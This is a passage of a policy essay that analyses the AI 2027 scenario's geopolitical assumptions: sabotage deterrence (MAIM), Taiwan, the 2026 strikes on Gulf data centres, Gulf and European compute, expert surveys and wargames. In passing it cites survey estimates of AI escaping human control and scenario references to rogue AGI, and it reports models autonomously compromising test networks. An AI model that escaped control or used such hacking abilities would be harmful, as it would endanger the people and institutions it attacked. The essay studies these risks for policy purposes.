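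Tabletop games offer some support for the smaller estimates. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that players in two tabletop exercises, one of them based on AI 2027, commonly secretly sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it, though the author had seen only a limited number of games.

### Hacking forecasts and results

Dean also forecast scores on Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. He expected the leading lab's best internal model to solve 80 per cent of them by December 2025 and all of them by December 2026, given up to ten attempts at each problem and at a cost no higher than a human expert's.

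Models have since completed much harder tasks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK AI Security Institute. In June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the ability to find them had improved in practice.

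On 1 December the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The test had no active defenders, the models ran with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Models this capable can still probably solve every Cybench problem, so Dean's forecast looks right and perhaps too cautious.

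However, Dean's sabotage estimates depend on the gap between the two countries, which was still small in 2026. In his table, the leader's horizon grows sixfold during that year. At that rate, the lag of four to seven months that the institute measured in mid-2026 makes the leader's horizon only 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as its rival's. That ratio is close to Dean's figure for December 2026, when he expected American attacks to slow China by 2 per cent, and far below the 23 times in the poll.

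### Mutual assured AI malfunction

"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, argues that the threat of sabotage could prevent a race to superintelligence. It calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI.

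1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate every other state, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI. They would rather risk a conflict than let it finish.
3. They are able to stop it, because frontier AI needs huge data centres, labs have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.
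4. The leading state, knowing this, would rather limit its AI development than lose the project or fight a war.
5. Each side therefore holds back from a bid for dominance, as long as its project stays visible and vulnerable to the other.

The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and, finally, wider hostilities. The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before anyone can use its AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

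Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt the first premise. They argue that China might stay only months behind or steal the finished model, and that a country could harden its nuclear forces enough to survive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that once AI does all the research on its successors, a lead of months could become overwhelming. The same assumption makes OpenBrain's two-month lead so valuable in AI 2027.

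### Red lines and visibility

AI improves in small steps, so a rival may never see one that, like a nuclear launch, clearly justifies an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing". MIRI adds that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that a foreign government has to judge this from a distance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line: a large fleet of fully autonomous AIs designing the next generation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to clarify their limits by talking, and to use mild sabotage as a warning if talking fails.

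AI 2027 illustrates how late this red line might come. In June 2027 AI does most of OpenBrain's research, but progress would still slow by half without human researchers, so the work is not fully autonomous. America catches the last Chinese spy in August, and Agent-4 surpasses every human researcher in September. In the race ending, superintelligence follows in December, which leaves China about three months to notice, decide and act. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this final stage to take months or years, so the scenario is at the short end of their range.

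AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes how the United States might mistakenly order an attack after seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, or might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many officials who had been watching Chinese AI. Spying also looks the same to its victim whether the spies want to monitor a project or steal from it.

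False alarms about a rival's secret bid for superintelligence could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of such a bid in a given year. If intelligence agencies would detect a real bid 80 per cent of the time, and would wrongly report one 10 per cent of the time when there was none, only about 30 per cent of their alarms would be correct. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a project that was not a secret bid for superintelligence.

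Inspections would reduce such mistakes, and MAIM calls for states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot yet see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with ordinary espionage, and that rivals who fear each other's sabotage will have a reason to accept inspections later. That is possible, but the early years would then be the most dangerous, because states would depend on espionage alone.

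### Hardened sites and early strikes

Sabotage may also fail. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state could put its data centres underground, spread its training over many sites or rebuild what it lost. MIRI notes that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. It adds that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

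In AI 2027, China's Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) resists American hackers, but it has so much of China's compute in one place that it is an excellent target for missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI data centres are too large and produce too much heat to bury easily. They add that a state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research even if nobody attacked. They also want states to agree not to harden their projects in ways that rivals would find threatening. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, since many measures that stop a rival's saboteurs also stop thieves and terrorists.

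The threat must also be believable. Wildeford and Delaney argue that China might not dare to sabotage a US project because American policy leaves open nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same policy to show that vague threats can work. If the policy does deter attacks, and Washington comes to treat AI data centres as critical infrastructure, it protects the projects that must stay vulnerable for MAIM to work.

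Researchers at RAND raised another difficulty, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A threatened state loses its project whether it stops work or ignores the threat and suffers the attack, so it might as well keep going and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to race would face delays and would reveal its hostile intentions, which would justify stronger measures. However, those measures bring both sides closer to war.

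Fear of an attack can provoke one. AI Frontiers describes how a country might reason that if its rivals think it is close, they will attack, so it should attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race rather than to MAIM, and they expect clear warnings to reduce it. This is a fair reply to critics who assume that the alternative is peace, but it is weaker against those who propose another way to avoid war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Both approaches would make a country less afraid of a rival's success, and so less likely to strike early.

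### Would AI make an attack on Taiwan more likely?

In the AI 2027 scenario, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC still supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips in August 2027. Chinese hawks therefore see an attack on Taiwan as a way to stop America's lead from growing.

An attack would interrupt the supply of new chips but leave installed chips in place. Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about 2.5 times between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027. If America's stock grew at that rate and lost 80 per cent of its new chips from August, it would have only about 21 per cent less compute in December than without the attack. After two years the loss would be about 67 per cent. An attack would achieve little if superintelligence were four months away, as it is in the scenario, and much more if it were several years away.

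China would also lose chips. In ChinaTalk's count for 2025, about two thirds of the compute came from foreign chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled or rented, and TSMC makes most of the world's best chips. This gives China a reason for restraint, but that reason will weaken as its own factories improve. New factories in America will strengthen the case for restraint, because they reduce what China could gain. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell chips made in Arizona. The chips still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging then, so the Arizona factory alone could not have replaced the Taiwanese supply.

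Wargames suggest that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would probably fail. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 24 games of an invasion set in 2026 for *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). In most of them China did not conquer the island, though the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. In 26 blockade games that CSIS published in 2025, energy was Taiwan's weakest point.

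These results are less reassuring about chip production than about Taiwan's independence. A blockade or even a failed invasion could close the factories, which need constant power and imported materials. The games also did not model leaders who believed that a rival was about to gain permanent dominance. Such leaders might accept a risk of defeat that would normally deter them.

On balance, AI gives China a stronger motive to cut off America's supply of Taiwanese chips, but mainly if China's leaders expect a long race. If they thought superintelligence was only months away, they would have more reason to attack American data centres directly, though they would also have much more to fear from America's response.

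### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres

Attacks on data centres were hypothetical when AI 2027 appeared. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their war against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. It is unclear whether Iran aimed at that site, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Georgia Tech described the attacks as the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres during a war.

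The strikes disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. Fortune (2026) noted that the US military also runs some of its work, including Anthropic's Claude, on Amazon's cloud.

Much of the damage proved permanent. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, taking the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon acknowledged on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Amazon wrote that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its backup design could withstand. Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims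 it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The region had by then been offline for about three months, so the claim adds little to the confirmed record.

These attacks support the scenario's assumption that a state at war may treat data centres as targets, and they show that cheap drones can disable one for more than six months. A delay that long would be decisive in AI 2027, where the lead is two months. But Iran hit ordinary cloud services during a war that had already begun. It was not trying to stop a frontier AI project and did not attack the territory of a nuclear power. The strikes are therefore poor evidence that China or the United States would start a conflict by bombing the other's data centres.

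The strikes on Amazon's data centres are better evidence of how owners react. Most of Amazon's customers had moved their work elsewhere before the losses became permanent. A bank can move its work more easily than a lab that needs hundreds of thousands of chips in one place, so a strike on a frontier lab's main site might do more lasting harm. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was also revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country now intends to replace the single site with a network of smaller, hardened ones, as MAIM's critics predicted a threatened state would do.

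## Gulf states, Europe and others outside the two-player race

The United Arab Emirates is building one of the largest AI sites outside the United States, but it plays no part in the plot of AI 2027. Like "Situational Awareness", that scenario treats the arrival of AGI as a contest between the United States and China. Other governments spy, protest or watch, but none of them affects the outcome.

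### What AI 2027 gives other countries

In May 2027 America's allies know little about OpenBrain's models. The company's promise to Britain's AI Security Institute covers only models it releases, and the European Union knows just as little because OpenBrain does not offer its best models there. In August the US government gives its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) some useful information and limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3, because it wants goodwill in case of a conflict.

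In *AI 2027*, European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" after the October leak and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Even in the slowdown ending, the scenario does not attribute the Oversight Committee's vote to the summits.

Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no major AGI project that could use them. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, some European leaders want their own AI effort but cannot build one. The Middle East, Africa and South America recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". Two years later, countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is clearly under American control.

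Taiwan matters more, though mainly as something to fight over. Later in the same ending, the peace treaty requires chip factories to switch to chips that can run only approved AIs. Many of those factories would presumably be Taiwanese, yet the story never mentions Taiwan's consent.

In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner treated the Gulf as a security risk. He wrote that the core infrastructure for AGI "must be controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". He feared that a host government could steal a model's weights or, once the race became tense, seize the data centre.

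### Why a third country might not matter

If two countries hold nearly all the world's compute, and compute determines how fast AI improves, no third country can build AGI first or catch up with whoever does. Dean forecasts that owners outside the United States and China will have 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2027. Even if one government could gather all of it, that government would have half as much compute as DeepCent and a quarter as much as OpenBrain.

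A latecomer would also run out of time. In AI 2027, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence. The UAE announced its AI campus in May 2025 and needed about 19 months to finish the first two buildings.

This is a good argument that no third country will win the race, but a much weaker argument that none can affect who wins, because a country can do that without training a frontier model.

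| Source of influence | Who has it | How it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and chipmaking tools | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | They can supply one side and refuse the other |
| Sites for data centres | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia | They can add compute to one side, and later cut it off |
| Capital | Gulf states' investment funds | They can pay for data centres in America as well as at home |
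| Energy | Gulf states, France, Norway | They can power sites when American grids are short of capacity |
| Rules | European Union, Britain | They can make access to their markets depend on safety tests |

Regulation has the least effect in AI 2027. A government can keep an unsafe product off its market, but OpenBrain does its most important work with models it does not sell. Real diplomacy has not made up for this, since neither the Paris Call nor the UN's appeal in November 2026 limited the two leading countries.

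### The countries that supply the chips

Supplier countries have much more power, because AI chips depend on a few companies. In Dean's forecast, TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced chip manufacturing and South Korea's SK Hynix makes about 60 per cent of high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other machines that chip factories need.

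The compute forecast for Europe 2031 suggests that growth in AI compute depends heavily on ASML's EUV machines, of which it expects about 700 to exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth between 2026 and 2031, not far above the roughly 370 gigawatts forecast for the world's total AI compute in 2031. Europe 2031 forecasts that shortages, mainly of these machines, will slow the growth of the world's compute from a factor of about 2.2 a year to 1.25 by 2031.

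A supplier's refusal could have a large effect even on the short timetable of AI 2027. Dean expects the world to add 60 million H100 equivalents in 2027 and finish the year with 100 million. If SK Hynix delivered no memory that year, no other supplier made up the shortfall, and chip production fell by 60 per cent, the year-end total would be 64 million, roughly what Dean expects by the middle of the year. That six-month setback is three times OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. The shortage would hurt American companies most, because they buy most of the chips.

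South Korea is very unlikely to do this, because it would destroy one of its most successful businesses and anger the United States, which protects it from North Korea. Taiwan also relies on American support. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say in where they go. These countries could therefore disrupt the race, but they have little freedom to do so against the United States.

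The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell EUV machines to China, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of other chipmaking tools.

### How the Gulf states got American chips

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule to control the spread of AI chips. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including the four main supplier countries, could buy chips without a national limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. Every other country, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia and more than half of the EU's members, was normally limited to about 50,000 H100 equivalents through 2027, though companies that met strict security standards could exceed that limit. The rule also restricted exports of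 the weights of the most advanced closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule before companies had to comply. Two days later, Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. At Dean's figure of 700 watts per H100 equivalent, it could hold about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, nearly 30 times the ordinary limit under the rule.

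G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

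Saudi Arabia works mainly through Humain, a company that its sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and xAI among its partners. In November 2025 Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with the company. Hours later, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to Humain and G42, provided they met security and reporting requirements (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026).

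If a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's earlier B200 is, each company could import about 87,500 H100 equivalents. That is slightly more than Huawei has at Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites. Together, the two allowances would be less than half a per cent of the 40 million H100 equivalents that Dean expected worldwide at the end of 2026.

### What they had built by December 2026

The Gulf states had built only a small part of what they had announced.

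| Project | Announced size | Position in late 2026 | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Two buildings for the first 200 MW complete | Emirati agencies and companies, among others |
| Humain with xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 | xAI |
| Humain with Nvidia | 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | First phase due to start in the last quarter of 2026 | An unnamed US customer for 50 MW |
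| Humain's Neom campus | Not settled | First customer signed | Nebius |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Not announced | Running | Humain's customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad |

In *UAE–US AI Campus*, Nagraj (2026) reported the completion of the two Emirati buildings on 8 December. They are not yet in normal use. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that G42's data-centre company is only now testing the equipment. The 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the planned campus.

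The buildings also need more chips than the 35,000 that G42's first authorisation allows. At about 3.1 kilowatts per chip, the figure implied by Humain's plan with Nvidia, those chips would use just over half of the 200 megawatts. Using the rest would depend on further licences, or on the easier access to chips that Washington gave approved Emirati organisations in July 2026.

American customers will use much of what Humain builds. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes a plan in which about 60 per cent of the capacity is for one American customer. Nebius, an AI cloud company based in Amsterdam, is the first customer for Humain's campus at Neom, a new Saudi development on the Red Sea (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026)). The AMD system was already serving customers in August,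 according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

Money may also limit Humain, even though a sovereign wealth fund owns it. In September the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions from other investors. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, thought it might struggle to find customers and to decide which projects to build first. The 27,000 chips in its latest plan are less than 5 per cent of the 600,000 it had said it would buy.

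### Do the deals help America or weaken it?

A paper from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for building computing capacity in the Gulf. The region has abundant energy and could become the world's third major centre of computing power, after the United States and China. Because its systems would depend on American companies, they would add to America's capacity and help it compete with Chinese technology across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

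Supporters also warn that Gulf states would turn to China if Washington refused them chips. That threat is weak for now, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export. Washington could therefore have asked for strict conditions without much risk of losing the Gulf to China, though this advantage will shrink if Chinese production grows.

Critics worry about losing both chips and models. Smugglers would find it hard to remove thousands of chips from a few large buildings that American companies help to run. A Chinese company could more easily rent the chips through an intermediary and use them remotely, as Chinese companies already do in other countries. A useful agreement must therefore restrict who can rent the chips as well as count them.

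Model theft is harder to prevent, because the host government controls the police and the land, and decides whether many of the staff can enter the country. A lab that kept its best weights at Stargate UAE would have to treat that government as a possible attacker. Encryption would help, but an insider with an administrator's credentials could get past it, as in the theft of Agent-2. A lab could reduce the danger by using Gulf sites only for models it already sells and keeping unreleased ones at home.

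War is a further danger. Iran threatened Stargate UAE in a video in April, and Reuters' sources said the site was near an air base that hosts American troops. After the attacks on Amazon, Phenomenal World (2026) described it as uncertain whether the Gulf's alliance with American technology companies would bring growth or "acute vulnerability". The Emirati planners' response includes air defences and underground buildings, which add costs that a site in Texas would not have.

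American politics could also slow the deals. Hancock reports that the upheaval at Nvidia over its chief executive's departure in November gave members of Congress new arguments for stricter chip controls. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told her that the Gulf deals rest on agreements between governments and would probably survive. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but pay more attention to who uses its chips.

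On balance, the deals are reasonable if American officials can check the customers and labs keep their secret models elsewhere. The available terms only partly establish that officials can make these checks, and they contain nothing about where labs must keep secret models.

### Europe's share

Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at about 5 per cent in 2026, down from 6 or 7 per cent in early 2025. It projects that the total capacity of known and announced European AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Because the rest of the world is building too, Europe's share rises only to 8 per cent in 2028 and then falls back to slightly above 5 per cent. France has 37 per cent of the European total in 2031, and Norway and Germany have 9 per cent each.

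These figures depend on companies building most of what they have announced. They also count data centres in Europe regardless of who owns them. An American cloud company's site in France adds to the European share, but the French government might have little control over the chips. The government would also need an American lab's permission to run that lab's best model.

In a more hopeful epilogue, Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15 per cent of the world's compute by 2031. It would need about 56 gigawatts, nearly three times as much as in the main forecast. According to the epilogue, Europe could use its place in the chip supply chain, which includes ASML, to obtain more American chips, and foreign governments and companies would then be more reluctant to cut it off from AI.

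Even 15 per cent of the world's compute would not necessarily produce a third competitor. A joint European project that gathered a third of that capacity would have 5 per cent of the world's compute, half of DeepCent's share in AI 2027. In the main forecast, it would have less than 2 per cent. Most of the extra capacity would also arrive in 2030 or 2031, far too late to affect the contest in AI 2027.

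The Gulf has the same timing problem. The UAE's 5 gigawatts would be about a sixth of the world's AI capacity at the start of 2026, but only 1.4 per cent of the capacity Europe 2031 projects for 2031. The site could still be more important than its share of capacity, because Stargate UAE alone would use slightly more power than Colossus 2, so a frontier lab could train a leading model there.

### Has anyone outside the race changed it?

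Of the countries outside the two-player race, the suppliers have changed it the most. If the Netherlands had sold China EUV machines, Chinese factories could probably make much better chips, and America's lead in compute would be smaller. The Dutch withheld the machines largely at Washington's request, so their influence came through an American policy, though that policy could not have worked without them.

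Countries that host data centres have increased the compute available to Chinese companies. By ChinaTalk's count, chips rented abroad supplied more than a third of it in 2025. AI 2027 counts many of the chips in Malaysia and Singapore towards China's strength but gives those countries' governments no decisions to make.

Neither the Gulf nor Europe had measurably changed the race by December 2026. The UAE's first 200 megawatts are less than 1 per cent of the world's AI capacity at the start of the year, and Europe has compute but no lab that competes for the lead. Gulf money has probably helped American companies build faster, but they could raise very large sums elsewhere. If AGI arrives in 2027, leaving both regions out of the scenario will have mattered little. If it arrives after 2030, the largest omission will probably be the supplier countries, which would have had several more years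 to decide who gets the chips.

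## How national-security specialists rated the scenarios

No study published by December 2026 appears to have surveyed national-security specialists on how plausible they find AI 2027 or "Situational Awareness". The workshop polls that Dean used came close to doing this on security, but one had only 27 participants and the other had 10.

Two larger surveys in 2026 asked about some of the same assumptions without naming the scenarios. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. 87 per cent of them had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) collected 362 responses from foreign-policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

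| Assumption in AI 2027 | Closest survey question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027 | When will AGI-like systems emerge? (IST) | Median 2032; 80% expect them by 2035 |
| Superintelligence follows within months | When will AGI lead to superintelligence? (IST) | Median gap of five years |
| Very few projects lead | How many actors will be able to build frontier AI in 2035? (CFR) | 46% lean towards two or three, 54% towards dozens |
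| Washington takes control of a lab | What would nationalising a lab do? (CFR) | Over 60% say it would concentrate AI capabilities |
| AI brings the US and China closer to war | How will AI affect escalation risks between them? (IST) | 54% say it will raise them, 7% lower them, 27% are unsure |
| The two countries cannot agree on limits | Should the US pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons? (IST) | 61% yes, 10% no, 17% unsure |
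| AI escapes human control | How likely is this within ten years? (IST) | Median 33%; the middle half range from 15% to 75% |

Neither survey published a rating of the two most distinctive claims, that China will steal a frontier model's weights and that it will merge its AI labs, though some IST respondents raised weight theft themselves as a danger of poor cybersecurity. The nationalisation question in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, was about what would follow if a leading lab came under direct state control within three years, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected that to happen.

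### A slower step to superintelligence

The IST respondents differ from AI 2027 most on how quickly superintelligence follows AGI. Their median date for AGI is only five years later than the scenario's, but they expect superintelligence to take another five years. In AI 2027, superintelligence arrives nine months after the first superhuman coder, which comes before AGI.

A two-month lead is more than a fifth of a nine-month transition from AGI to superintelligence, but only a thirtieth of a five-year one. Five years would also give governments time to build chip factories, pass laws and test ways of inspecting data centres. Someone could therefore accept that AGI is close and still think the two governments would face much less pressure than they do in the story. Twenty respondents said the transition would never happen.

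The respondents' dates may be too late. IST collected the answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and several respondents said they had shortened their own timelines in recent months. Todd found that AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated recent progress, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. If the IST respondents also underestimated progress, their answers understate how plausible AI 2027 is.

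### Who answered

Neither group is a random sample. IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. The Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, supported the survey. All respondents were based in the United States, so the survey doesn't measure how Chinese specialists see the same questions.

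CFR surveyed its own members and those of a network of foreign policy institutes. Only 39 per cent of respondents rated themselves familiar with technical developments in AI, compared with 73 per cent for international relations. Respondents aged 65 or over made up 41 per cent of the sample, and 32 per cent of them expected AI capabilities to stay concentrated in 2035, compared with 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, about 57 per cent of respondents expected concentration, so the majority for diffusion in the table depends on that group.

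### Doubting the AI and doubting the politics

Some specialists reject the scenarios because they doubt the assumptions about AI. In IST's open comments, several people argued that AGI is not a useful idea for policy, and that companies define it in ways that attract investment. Others considered current language models too unreliable for national-security work. If they are right, the theft, the race and the government takeover never become urgent, but Todd's results are evidence against their view.

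Others expect powerful AI soon but doubt the scenarios' political assumptions. Max Harms of MIRI, for example, thinks Chinese leaders would be content to follow closely behind. An IST respondent suggested that the decisive contest might be over "which models become the default infrastructure for third-country governments", rather than who reaches the frontier first. Nardo argues that many methods for forecasting technical progress fail when applied to politics, and has the impression that the AI Futures Project treats the political response as an input from outside its models. If so, accurate forecasts of AI capabilities would be no reason to trust the team's predictions about what Beijing or Washington will do.

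The IST figures suggest that this second group is large. If everyone answered both questions, at least 41 per cent of respondents expect AGI by 2035 and want arms control for AI-enabled weapons. A pause in AI research would go much further than a weapons treaty, but people who thought a race unavoidable would have little reason to support even such a treaty. On the pace of development, 32 per cent of respondents leaned towards safety, 29 per cent leaned towards speed and 38 per cent wanted a balance.

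The specialists had less faith in diplomacy. IST's respondents had less confidence in international coordination than in any other safeguard listed. More than 80 per cent of CFR's experts expected AI governance to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and they thought a binding worldwide agreement would most likely start with one between the United States and China. Both results are close to AI 2027, in which treaty talks fail.

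IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Its foreword states that a majority of respondents put the actual risk at or above their own limit, but that majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave both figures, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Many of the rest felt unable to name a limit, so the result is weaker evidence of opposition to racing than the foreword suggests.

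### How tabletop exercises on AGI work

In tabletop exercises, participants decide what they would do in a crisis rather than predict what will happen. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND has run hundreds of them. Rich Girven, one of the organisers, said that at an earlier stage of the programme the team had run 52 games covering nine crisis scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player-hours. Each game lasts two hours, so the average game had about 13 players. Players included policymakers, researchers and industry leaders.

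In RAND's games, the players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players read reports about the crisis, debate options that their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In some games, further news then changes the situation.

In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten games about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants included senior officials. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, cover four games about a robot insurgency.

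RAND's "Two Moonshots" game is the closest to AI 2027. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of the game in *Infinite Potential*. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

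The players wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the company really had AGI. They often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and they looked for ways to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. These ideas are closer to the early contracts in AI 2027 than to its plan for seizing data centres.

Players in the games disagreed about how to respond to China. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. AI 2027's Oversight Committee divides along similar lines. The games make that division more believable, but they don't show which side would win the vote.

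*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result. In the games, governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share, and international negotiations were too slow for the crisis. The paper suggests using public funding and procurement to obtain more information. In AI 2027, the White House gains its influence over OpenBrain in a similar way, through a Pentagon contract.

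### Why a game is weak evidence

In Two Moonshots, the organisers included the Chinese programme as a premise, so the players' actions are not evidence that such a programme is likely. The same is true of the theft in the AI Futures Project's exercises.

RAND's players also take only the American side. They can debate how Beijing might react, but no Chinese official is there to surprise them. They face no consequences for recommending a cyberattack, while a real official has to think about retaliation, the courts and the next election. Lobbying and a quarrel between the Pentagon and one company partly influenced Washington's decisions about AI in 2026, and such pressures are hard to reproduce in an afternoon.

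The number of games is also small. Even if all six groups in Two Moonshots had recommended the same response, and the groups were a random sample, the share of similar groups that would do so could still be as low as about 61 per cent. The players disagreed, so the results are an even weaker basis for a forecast. Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction.

Games are more useful for finding gaps in a government's preparations, especially when other methods find the same gap. Players in the American games wanted a better way to check what companies told them, and the European governments had no independent source of information. IST's respondents complained that their government could not test AI systems on its own. These findings make it quite believable that officials would rely on OpenBrain for information about its models, as they do in AI 2027.

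### What the think tanks advise

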